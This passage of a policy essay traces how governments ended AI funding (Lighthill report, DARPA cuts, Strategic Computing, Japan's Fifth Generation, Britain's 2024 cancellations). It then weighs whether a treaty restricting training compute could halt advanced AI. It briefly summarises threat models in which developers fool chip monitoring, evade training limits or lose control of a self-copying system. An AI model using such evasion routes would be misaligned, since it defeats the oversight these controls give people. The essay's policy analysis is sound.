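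The council may already have known what view it wanted. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that it gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, links this to worries about the cost of the computers. Jim Howe, who later ran Edinburgh's AI department, gives a different reason for the review in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), writing that the council ordered it after hearing that the senior researchers there were feuding. Both could be true, since a quarrel among the people running a project is unlikely to reassure a sponsor worried about its cost.

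Lighthill worked on the report for 39 days and charged £491.40. He divided AI into three categories:

- A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed text.
- C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system.
- B was a "bridge" between the two, which he called building robots. It included chess programs and anything else that imitated a human ability without doing a useful job.

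He thought A and C had made respectable progress, though less than their researchers had hoped. He also thought B had failed and that without it there was no reason to treat AI as a single field.

His main technical argument was about what he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *b* choices at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, it has to consider

*b* × *b* × … × *b* = *b*ᵈ

possible sequences. With ten choices a step, that means a million sequences for six steps and ten million for seven. A computer ten times as fast therefore sees only one step further in the same time. Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when people supplied them with a great deal of knowledge about one narrow problem, and that faster machines would not change this much.

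Lighthill made no costed recommendations. He predicted that AI would split in two over the next 25 years, and that work in category B would lose prestige and then funding. But he was writing for the body that funded the work, so his prediction could help cause that loss.

### The researchers' reply

In 1973 the council published the survey with comments by four other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, *Lighthill Report*). The contributors disagreed mainly about category B. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, thought the letter should stand for basic research into what kinds of mechanism could produce intelligent behaviour, and he doubted that the other two categories could flourish without it. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers without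 asking for their opinions. McCarthy, one of those Americans, pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers.

The researchers also took their case outside the council. In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London, where Michie, John McCarthy and Richard Gregory, who had helped to found the Edinburgh department, faced Lighthill. According to Agar's notes, eleven researchers at American institutions had written to Flowers that May. Michie also obtained part of a confidential paper that Flowers had written for the council. Some of the resistance was therefore organised, but the decision belonged to the SRC, and nobody with power over it took up the researchers' cause.

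They were also divided. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, another founder of the Edinburgh department, agreed with Lighthill on almost everything. He thought AI was mainly useful for understanding the human mind, and in his comment he coined the term "cognitive science" for that work. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, also broadly agreed with Lighthill and called AI a "pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities. Lighthill had observed that scientists with military sponsors tend to avoid disagreeing in public, in the hope of more money for everyone. He thought a poorer country needed open argument, and he invited it. The disagreement probably made it easier for the council to act, because the council could find respected scientists on either side.

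### What happened to British AI research

Bushell writes that British funding for basic AI research quickly dried up. The research continued, however. In 1974 a committee at Edinburgh University recommended keeping AI, and the university merged most of the work into one department and gave Michie a separate unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. By 1979 the department had only four academic staff, according to Williams (2024).

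Those few people still did influential work. One of them, David Warren, developed Edinburgh's version of Prolog, a language for writing programs as logical statements. Howe says it strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build a new kind of intelligent computer. Fear of falling behind Japan led the British government to reverse its cuts and start its own programme, Alvey, in 1983. Alvey money helped Edinburgh's AI department grow from four academic staff to fifteen.

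Some of the work came back under another name. Alvey's planners called it "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name that fitted Lighthill's view that programs needed detailed knowledge of a subject. Even Needham had changed his advice by October 1982, when he and a colleague recommended strengthening Edinburgh's staff and facilities. That November, Lighthill wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, partly by letting the university move Michie aside.

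The history of this resistance comes mostly from well-known people at Edinburgh. Michie kept his papers, and the British Library now has them. A student who could not get a grant in 1975 and went into another field would have left no such record. Staff numbers in one department are also a poor measure of how much the country lost.

### The American cuts of the 1970s

American researchers had a richer sponsor, DARPA, and lost its goodwill more gradually. In the 1960s it gave large grants with few conditions to AI groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In 1969, amid public anger over the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research with a direct and apparent military use. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but Roland and Shiman (2002) explain in *Strategic Computing* that the department had already changed its policies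 and kept the new ones.

The amendment mainly changed what researchers had to promise. The National Research Council found that DARPA's payments to the three big universities hardly fell, though officials demanded more reports and tangible results. The Lighthill report then led the Defense Department to appoint its own panel on AI, which included some leading researchers in the field and raised some of the same doubts. DARPA moved money out of robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own movements.

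George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who became DARPA's director in 1975, asked every project what was new about it, how he would measure its success and what it would deliver by when. A group of AI researchers came to see him and, as he remembered it, told him his job was to give money to good people and not ask questions, but he refused. Roland and Shiman report that basic research fell from about 60 per cent of the computing office's budget in the early 1970s to roughly 40 per cent under Heilmeier, while applied work rose from about 40 per cent to roughly 60. The office's total budget stagnated.

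The researchers could not stop any of this. They also opposed the next head of the computing office, an army colonel called Dave Russell, because he lacked his predecessors' standing, but he got the job. Congress did not help them because it had already demanded military results. The account of the meeting with Heilmeier is his own, so it probably doesn't show the researchers' arguments at their best.

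Their position improved when Robert Kahn, an engineer who had helped to design the internet, took over DARPA's computing office in 1979. He accepted the job on condition that the office's budget would grow, which the delegation had failed to achieve from outside the agency. By 1982 the budget had reached $82 million.

#### The end of the speech programme

In 1971 DARPA began a programme to build a computer that could understand continuous speech. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office, went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a second five-year project to follow. His advisers persuaded him to reduce the goal from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, spoken by anyone, to 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room.

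Five years later a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But researchers and officials had not agreed in advance on exactly how to test the systems, so they disagreed about the result. DARPA decided the programme had fallen short and did not fund the second five years.

This was a termination in the strict sense, but it applied only to DARPA's programme. IBM and other companies continued to work on speech. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical method for recognising speech at Carnegie Mellon, moved to IBM in 1975 and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984 and began giving Dragon contracts two years later. In 1997 Dragon released a program that could take dictation at normal speaking speed.

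The National Research Council's history records the argument over the tests but no campaign to save the programme. This may be because the second phase was only an intention, so no jobs or contracts depended on it yet. The history draws mainly on published accounts and interviews with leaders of research centres, which might not reveal a private appeal to DARPA.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA resumed funding speech research as part of Strategic Computing, a programme it announced in 1983 and expected to cost $1 billion over ten years. Kahn, who designed the programme, thought of it as a pyramid. Better microchips at the bottom would make faster computers possible, those computers would run AI software, and the software would produce machine intelligence at the top. The planners wanted machines that could carry out ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a person.

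Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, linked the plan to Ronald Reagan's military build-up and to fears about Japan's Fifth Generation project. He also offered the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots, the Army a driverless vehicle and the Navy a system to help manage battles. About 60 per cent of the money went to industry. Of the 30 main contractors working on software or AI, more than 20 were established defence companies. This looks like the kind of programme that its beneficiaries would defend.

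The figures below, from the National Research Council, are in millions of dollars and include Strategic Computing.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, basic AI research | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| DARPA, applied AI research | 56 | 78 | 138 | 135.5 | 151 |
| All federal AI research | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |

Over these five years Strategic Computing supplied $435 million, or about 42 per cent of all federal spending on AI research, so ending it would remove much of the field's federal funding.

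#### Critics who wanted less of it

The best-known outside critics were Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group founded by computer scientists in California in the early 1980s. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had helped build DARPA's first computer network. In 1984 he and two colleagues, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, published an assessment of Strategic Computing. They argued that nobody could make such software reliable enough for war, because nobody can foresee or test for every situation in a battle. They were especially alarmed that DARPA's plan mentioned missile defence as a case where people might have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

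CPSR's members campaigned against the programme's military aims, and many worked in research fields that it funded. Terry Winograd was a founding member and later the group's president. His program for conversing in English about toy blocks was the only robot work that Lighthill had warmly praised.

CPSR did not stop Strategic Computing, and federal spending on AI more than doubled between 1984 and 1988. Some CPSR members turned to Reagan's much larger missile defence plan, which depended on the same kind of software. Their warnings may have made some people in Washington more sceptical about military AI, but the official who eventually cut the programme gave different reasons.

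#### Schwartz's cuts and those who wanted more

In November 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office from Saul Amarel, an AI researcher. Schwartz thought that AI was still a collection of separate techniques without general principles, a view close to Lighthill's. He compared funding research to surfing. He said an agency should wait for a wave and ride it, and that AI was not the next wave. He cut the AI work sharply and favoured parallel computers, which share a problem among many processors.

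The table does not really show Schwartz's cuts. DARPA's funding for basic AI research fell by 18 per cent in 1988, but its funding for applied work grew by 11 per cent, so the total rose slightly. The 1988 fiscal year had begun a month before Schwartz arrived, and most of his cuts would have come later. Pamela McCorduck, a historian who knew many of the field's pioneers, called the cuts deep and brutal, which gives some idea of how the researchers felt.

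The programme's defenders were weaker than one would expect from the list of contractors. Large defence companies had many other contracts and little reason to quarrel with the Pentagon over this one. A small industry had grown up around Strategic Computing to build special computers for AI programs, but cheaper general-purpose machines from companies such as Sun Microsystems ruined it. Contractors also struggled to meet the programme's highly publicised targets. The driverless Army vehicle lost its funding in the late 1980s, although DARPA continued to support a robot van at Carnegie Mellon.

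Schwartz's preference for parallel computers helped computer designers and hurt AI researchers, which divided the defenders further, much as Glushko's new rockets had divided the people building the N1. Steven Squires, who managed the work on parallel machines and became chief scientist of Strategic Computing, briefly ran the office after Schwartz left in September 1989.

It is hard to establish who inside DARPA resisted the cuts. Roland and Shiman found that veterans of the programme disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements but seldom discussed one another on the record. DARPA had commissioned their history and promised them access to its files, but they never got full access. Howard Frank, a later director of the computing office, then withdrew the funding. He thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use a critical one against it.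 Roland finished the book without DARPA's money. He found some of the best documents in the garages and attics of former employees.

#### How Strategic Computing disappeared

Strategic Computing ended without an announcement. Its managers dropped the parts that had done badly, kept the ones that had done well and called the result "high performance computing". They changed the goal from machine intelligence to "grand challenges", hard scientific problems such as predicting the weather. Roland and Shiman write that the strategy and even the tactics stayed the same.

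Congress gave the new label a legal basis in the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991. The Energy Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation joined DARPA in the effort, and by 1993 the old name was no longer in use. The computer designers had no reason to fight the change, because their work had gained sponsors under a new label and had not, strictly speaking, been terminated.

AI researchers lost substantial support from DARPA, but not all of it. DARPA gave up the promise of machine intelligence, and a budget that included its basic AI research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. But it still spent about $60 million on a programme for intelligent systems and software in 1995, and it continued to fund speech research. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the American military organised transport with DART, a planning program that had come out of this work. Officials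 later claimed that DART alone had repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI.

Congress never voted separately on whether to give up machine intelligence. The cuts came as many small decisions, as with the science grants of 2025. A new programme followed that was popular in Congress and some AI researchers could join.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's project, which had alarmed Britain and the United States, ended more simply. The trade ministry started it in 1982 as a ten-year plan to develop computers that could reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The ministry had hoped that companies would share the cost, but they were cautious, and the government paid for nearly all of it. The bill was about ¥54 billion, or more than $400 million.

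Researchers at the project's institute in Tokyo built parallel computers that ran logical programs quickly, but did not achieve the human-like abilities that the early publicity had promised. Ordinary computers had by then become so fast that few customers wanted specialised ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. It paid for a smaller follow-up project, which ended in 1995, and the institute closed.

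The project's design gave people little reason to oppose its ending. It had an end date from the beginning, so supporters would have needed a new decision to continue it. Its researchers were mostly on loan from companies such as Fujitsu and Hitachi and had jobs to return to. The ministry was also starting another ten-year programme, Real World Computing, which included work on neural networks, a method loosely modelled on the brain.

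The Fifth Generation project is weak evidence that a government can cancel an AI programme without organised opposition, because the ministry let it run its full course. Ministry officials and company managers also did much of their bargaining in private, so some of the researchers may have pressed hard for a larger successor and lost without foreign observers hearing about it.

### Britain's cancelled computers

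Edinburgh lost out again in August 2024. The Labour government that had taken office the month before said it would not go ahead with £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. Of this, £800 million was for an exascale supercomputer (one that can do a billion billion calculations a second) at Edinburgh University, and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a group of powerful computers that British researchers can share.

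Ministers said the previous government had promised the money without setting it aside, which the Conservatives disputed. The decision mostly stopped future spending, because the computer did not exist yet and the government closed nothing that was already running. However, the university had already spent about £31 million on a building for the machine. The government also kept an earlier £300 million for the AI Research Resource, which was paying for new machines at Bristol and Cambridge.

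People objected immediately and in public. The University of Edinburgh's principal, Peter Mathieson, asked for an urgent meeting with the science secretary. The trade association techUK warned that Britain could lose out to other countries, and the Scottish technology entrepreneur Chris van der Kuyl called the decision idiotic. None of them could veto the decision, and the cabinet could drop the plans without a vote in parliament.

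Ten months later, in June 2025, the government largely reversed itself. It promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh and about £1 billion to make the AI Research Resource twenty times as powerful by 2030. Together these exceed the £1.3 billion it had shelved, although they cover different machines and a different period.

Bristol's computer, Isambard-AI, opened fully in July 2025, but it was funded with earlier money that ministers had kept. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to make the Cambridge computing centre about six times as powerful. The Edinburgh machine is a much larger project, and the promise to fund it does not guarantee that the university will get it on time.

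AI research in Britain would have continued without this, since private companies were already paying for much of it. The cancellation mattered more to university researchers, who could not easily buy time on computers of that size.

The government might well have reversed the cancellation without any protest, once it could announce the spending as its own plan. In July 2024, a week before the cancellation became public, it asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a plan for AI. He published it in January 2025 and recommended a large increase in public computing power, which ministers accepted. They also wanted faster economic growth and had begun to present AI as a way to get it. Universities and technology companies kept up the pressure through the autumn, which may have helped.

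## Could a government halt advanced AI by ending its own support?

A government that stopped funding AI would barely slow the most advanced work, because companies pay for nearly all of it. To halt that work within its borders, the government would have to ban it, which usually takes a new law and gives the companies ample opportunity to resist. Developers elsewhere could continue, so people who want a lasting halt usually propose an international agreement led by the United States and China.

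### Who pays for advanced AI

Training an advanced AI system, in which it learns from huge quantities of data, can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips. Those chips and the data centres that house them are the largest expense. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* reported that the four companies planned $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025. The total has hardly changed since, as *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up their October forecasts and got $720 billion to $740 billion. Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

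The US government spends far less on AI research. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts the White House's 2026 request for AI research and development at $2.8 billion, which the four companies spend in about a day and a half. The White House wants the United States to dominate AI, but for research mainly about AI it requested about a fifth less than agencies expected to spend in 2025. The cut is compatible with that goal if industry supplies most of the money, and the council says it intends public research to complement industry's investment.

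The military wants to spend more on AI. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a plan to build secure data centres for government-owned AI supercomputers. DefenseScoop (2026) also reported a larger request for drones, autonomous systems and logistics, much of which probably has little to do with the most advanced AI. In the previous year's request for AI and autonomy, $9.4 billion of the $13.4 billion was for aerial drones, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

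| US government request | Amount | Compared with the companies' plans ($730 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development, 2026 | $2.8 billion | 0.4% |
| Pentagon AI computing, 2027 | $29.5 billion | 4% |
| Pentagon drones, autonomy and logistics, 2027 | $53.6 billion | 7% |

Even if Congress granted all of this and none of it overlapped, the total would be about 12 per cent of what the companies plan to spend. Congress may well refuse some of it. About a month before the 2027 fiscal year began, CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* called the fate of $350 billion of the defence request uncertain. That $350 billion includes all of a $4.2 billion request for military AI infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*.

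The comparison is rough because it sets research budgets against construction spending and leaves out secret programmes. But no plausible correction would show that the US government still has the influence it had in the 1980s, when one Pentagon agency could cut off funding for much of the field.

Investors and lenders are now the ones who could end support for advanced AI, and some of them are uneasy. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion of its market value in a day after its October results. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times article, says that Google, Meta and Amazon together used about $45 billion more cash in the third quarter than their businesses generated. They are borrowing to cover the difference. If lenders stopped,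 the companies would have to build less, but they could keep training AI systems on the chips they already have.

### Money, purchases and prohibition

A government can stop funding AI, stop buying it or forbid the work. Only the first is a termination in the strict sense.

Ending public funding would mainly hurt university researchers, as Britain's cancellation of the Edinburgh supercomputer did in 2024. Ending that funding could even make advanced AI more dangerous, because some public money pays for standards and ways of testing AI systems.

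Purchases give the government a little more influence, since the Pentagon is adding commercial AI models to its systems for managing battles, detecting threats and organising supplies. But a fast-growing company can replace a lost customer. If a company's revenue were growing by 48 per cent a year, as that of Microsoft's Azure cloud business is, and the government provided 5 per cent of it, the company could lose the government's business and return to its old revenue in about seven weeks. A government could go further and refuse to buy from any company that trains systems above a certain size. That would work only on a company that valued government contracts more than staying ahead of its competitors, and the armed forces would lose tools they want.

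A ban would apply to the companies' own work. It would resemble Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops more than the cancellation of the Avro Arrow, because the government would be stopping something that others pay for.

Annual budgets favour those who want to stop a public programme, because its funding lapses unless Congress and the president agree to renew it. Private work continues unless they agree to forbid it, so the advantage shifts to those who want to keep it going. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an even chance of agreeing to any bill and decide independently. A bill then becomes law one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A public programme that needed a bill to continue would end seven times out of eight, which is also how often a private industry would survive a bill to ban it. Real budgets are less fragile than this, because Congress passes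 stopgap laws. But the companies would still have an easier task than the public programme's supporters, since they would need only one of the three to reject a ban.

A British cabinet with a secure majority could pass a ban more easily, but the ban would achieve less because most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres.

Some AI developers have temporarily paused parts of their own work. A company that does this decides what to stop and when to restart, and it keeps its staff and chips, much as Jimmy Carter's test flights kept the B-1 bomber available to his successor. Its competitors can keep working and may catch up. Such a pause shows that stopping is technically possible and that a company will sometimes accept the drawbacks for a while, but it is weak evidence about whether a government could impose a halt on every company, including unwilling ones.

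### What a prohibition would have to control

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that wanted to restrain AI would still be able to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt. He assumes a system of controls taken from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote.

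The draft treaty would restrict training by the amount of computing used, measured in arithmetic operations. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require official approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Some existing models exceed the ban's threshold, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could go on using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

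To enforce the limits, governments would gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or training easier to hide. Each country would let others check that it was complying.

Halting AI by controlling chips is practical only because training needs so many of them. A system that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful. Once a dangerous system exists, a government would have to control much smaller groups of chips, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of the system is gone.

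Barnett describes fifteen developments that could take away the option of restraint, in four groups.

- **Hardware.** Governments could lose track of chips through smuggling, secret stockpiles or the spread of chip factories. Developers might also find ways to fool the monitoring.
- **Training limits.** Developers could learn to train a large system across many small sites, or to train an equally capable one with less computing. Restrictions on research could fail.
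- **Dangerous systems.** Somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous system, release it or lose control of one that can copy itself.
- **Politics.** People could come to depend on AI, companies could become too influential, or states could refuse inspections or decline to punish violations. A war or a wider spread of AI developers could make agreement harder.

He judges five of the fifteen almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the creation of a dangerous system. Estimates of how much better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year.

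The range matters a great deal to anyone setting a limit. If a dangerous system would need *C* operations today, the limit is *T*, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the system comes within the limit after

*t* = log(*C* / *T*) / log(*g*)

years. Suppose *C* is 10²⁷ and *T* is 10²⁴. The limit would then work for 6.3 years if *g* is 3, but for only 1.7 years if it is 60. This is why the proposal has to restrict research as well as chips, and telling scientists what they may not study is probably the most intrusive part of it.

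The exemption for small groups of chips has a similar weakness. The draft would leave up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 would take about four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. That is slow enough to make cheating unattractive today, but if training methods became a hundred times more efficient, the same chips could do equivalent work in about two weeks.

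Barnett concludes that governments should start now with steps such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their systems can do, which would not themselves stop AI development. He argues that nobody will be able to recognise the point of no return in advance, so waiting for clear evidence is dangerous. But this argument would apply equally well in any year. It supports light precautions better than burdensome ones, and most of what he recommends for now is fairly light.

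### Could one country stop alone?

AI meets few of the conditions that have helped states give up a technology unilaterally. In his 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, Maas judged that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI, and the case for that has since grown stronger. AI already earns money, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026. No single institution owns AI. Public aversion might develop, but many people use AI every day.

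The decision would also involve more people than the quiet cancellations of the past, which only a few people decided. A US president who wanted to ban advanced AI would normally need Congress, and the companies would have time to lobby it.

A substitute also helped in several of those cases. Nothing can replace a technology with so many uses, but a halt on training could leave existing AI systems running. Customers would lose only the improvements they had hoped for, so they would have less reason to fight the halt than if the government switched off systems they already used. Investors would have more reason to fight it than customers, because the companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

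AI is easier to stop than most technologies in one respect, because a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, and they rely on a few suppliers for essential machines and memory. Cutting off the supply of chips could halt AI development, which ending grants cannot do. But the United States would need other governments to help, because the most important factories are in Taiwan and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

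The other difficulty is that rivals could keep developing the technology. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The estimate depends on how far behind Chinese developers are, which outsiders can judge only from the systems they release. If it is roughly right, a country that stopped alone would give up its lead and delay the danger only briefly. A short delay might still be useful if the government had a specific task to finish in that time, such as securing data centres or negotiating with China.

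### Who would resist a halt?

AI companies have the most to lose. Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation, partly because the people who run them tend to believe in building AI. He points to Leading the Future, a political fund that AI investors and executives started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. He also thinks companies could use their own AI systems to sway public opinion, and cites a report that one company had apparently paid for an AI-written news site that attacked its critics.

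Technology companies spend little on lobbying compared with the investments it protects. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, according to federal disclosure records. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying on all subjects, which is less than 0.02% of the $135 billion or more it expects to invest in 2026. The records understate the companies' efforts because they leave out gifts to political funds, advertising and private conversations between executives and ministers. They also do not show how often the lobbying worked.

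The companies would have allies in opposing a halt. Chip makers would lose orders, and districts with new data centres would lose construction work. Lenders would worry about their money, since Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The armed forces would not want to give up a tool that a rival might keep.

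Barnett also expects resistance to grow as people come to rely on AI for work, medicine and companionship. The same policy feedback protects old programmes, except that here private spending creates the supporters. This is a forecast, and he accepts that job losses or misuse of AI could instead turn people against it. He considers companies' influence reversible but society's dependence hard to reverse. That seems right, because a new law or an election can weaken a lobby faster than a hospital can reorganise its work.

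The US government would have to change its own policy. In May 2026 the National Science and Technology Council named American dominance in AI as a purpose of public research. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House sought to limit regulation and speed up the building of data centres. Buntz (2026) reported in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* that, in its 2027 budget request, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10 per cent cut to research outside defence.

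### Who would support one?

The benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would be spread across everyone, including people not yet born, so by Olson's argument, people who support preventing one will be hard to organise. They have still organised to some extent. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public accepts it. But signing takes little effort and does not show that the signatories would vote on the issue or give money to the cause.

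Some support comes from employees of AI companies, who signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Employees usually defend the programme that pays them, as Avro's workers and the N1's engineers did. In the nearest precedent, computer scientists campaigned against Strategic Computing, which funded many of their fields, but failed to stop it. AI companies depend heavily on a fairly small number of skilled researchers, so their staff may have more influence if they are willing to risk their jobs and shares.

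Several company leaders have said that the AI they are building could be disastrous. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, and Elon Musk, who has said that AI development would continue without him. A person who fears disaster but expects development to continue without them can consistently refuse to stop alone and support a rule that stops everybody.

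A general limit might even suit some companies financially, because they could sell the systems they already have without spending hundreds of billions of dollars to keep up with one another. It would hardly suit chip makers, and a company that was behind would object to a rule that kept it there. The industry might therefore divide over a halt, as the N1's builders did over the rocket's failures, and that would help supporters of a halt.

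### One project run by the state

A government could also gain the power to stop AI by taking over its development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control what everyone else builds. The scenario draws on ideas from Amodei and from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI and prefer an international halt, so they are not neutral judges of it.

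They see two advantages. One authority could impose safeguards on all the work, and fewer people could steal or misuse the results. They rate the risk of misuse as low, but the risks of war, losing control of the AI and a lasting concentration of power as high.

Such a project would make advanced AI easier to halt only if it absorbed or replaced the private companies. One government would then own the computers and employ the researchers, so a president or Congress could close the project as they closed earlier programmes. If the companies carried on alongside it, the government would only have added another developer.

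Taking over the whole industry would also be extremely expensive. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is about half the Pentagon's record $1.5 trillion request for 2027. Much of that spending serves ordinary customers, so a state project could be smaller. Even so, Congress would have to approve very large sums every year, which would give opponents regular chances to end the project.

However, the project would quickly gain defenders. The Pentagon wants to build its AI data centres at several sites, and each would bring jobs to a member of Congress's district. Officers who had planned operations around the project's systems would want to keep those systems, and contractors would prefer that the government could not easily end their contracts.

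Secrecy would make it harder to judge whether the project should continue, and it might not keep the work from rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to debate what it is doing. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb, despite very strict security. He concludes that rivals would stay close behind a secret AI project and leave it little time for work on safety.

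The Manhattan Project also shows that a programme can outlast its original purpose even when one sponsor has complete legal control over it. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was not close, and it surrendered in May 1945. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on principle once the German threat had gone. The project's leaders had found other reasons to finish, and the first test took place in July 1945.

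Fear of rivals would probably be stronger in an AI project, since its stated aim would be to win. Barnett and Scher suggest that other countries might threaten to sabotage it. An official who proposed stopping would have to argue that the government's own system was more dangerous than a competitor's, and the people best able to assess that would work for the project. Barnett and Scher list as a research question how such a project could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous, which suggests that nobody yet has a good answer.

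### The case for an international agreement

A halt by several countries would address the main weakness of a halt by one country. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead it, because most advanced development happens there and the two could pressure almost everyone else. They would be the first members of the council overseeing the halt. Inspectors would check monitored data centres, and governments could use satellite images, records of electricity use and reports from whistleblowers. The halt might last for decades.

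The argument for a halt depends on the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and they regard that as unacceptable. Somebody who agrees, and who thinks a halt would halve the risk, should be willing to make large sacrifices for one. The reason to do so is much weaker if the risk is one in a thousand, or if researchers would not make good use of the extra time.

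The draft's supporters admit that it would give up useful technology, cost the industry money, surrender America's lead and expose secrets to inspectors. They also say the political will for it does not exist. Giving up useful technology could be dangerous. Maas notes that even the thinkers who worry most about AI have usually wanted people to build it eventually, because a safe version might help prevent other disasters. This objection applies more to a permanent halt than to a temporary one, but a halt with no agreed end might become permanent.

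The first attempt to control nuclear weapons offers little encouragement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused, apparently because it thought the plan would preserve America's advantage. According to one work that Hatz reviews, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to stop other countries from acquiring the weapons. China might likewise see a limit on AI training as a way to keep it behind. But the limit would also end the United States' lead, so each side could suspect that the other was gaining more.

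Inspection would also be difficult. AI is software with thousands of peaceful uses, and a secret laboratory needs no uranium. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspectors. Barnett replies that later treaties let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Rivals will therefore sometimes accept intrusive checks, but counting missiles is easier than finding out what a computer in a military data centre has been doing.

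Enforcement could be dangerous too. The draft begins with sanctions and allows the parties to disrupt forbidden work if those fail. Barnett accepts that this might mean military force in extreme cases. He thinks leaders who feared AI enough to stop their own work on it would also act against somebody else's. But they might be deterred if the violator had nuclear weapons.

An agreement to stop would also be fragile, like a joint programme that any partner can leave. If the United States and China each had an independent 5 per cent chance of leaving each year, and either departure would end the halt, it would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If each had a 1 per cent chance of leaving, the halt would have an 82 per cent chance of lasting that long. The threat of a court case helped to keep Britain in Concorde in 1965, but neither the United States nor China could bring a case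 that the other feared. The halt would therefore last only as long as both governments expected to lose more by leaving than by staying.

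## Can a government end AI safety work without resistance?

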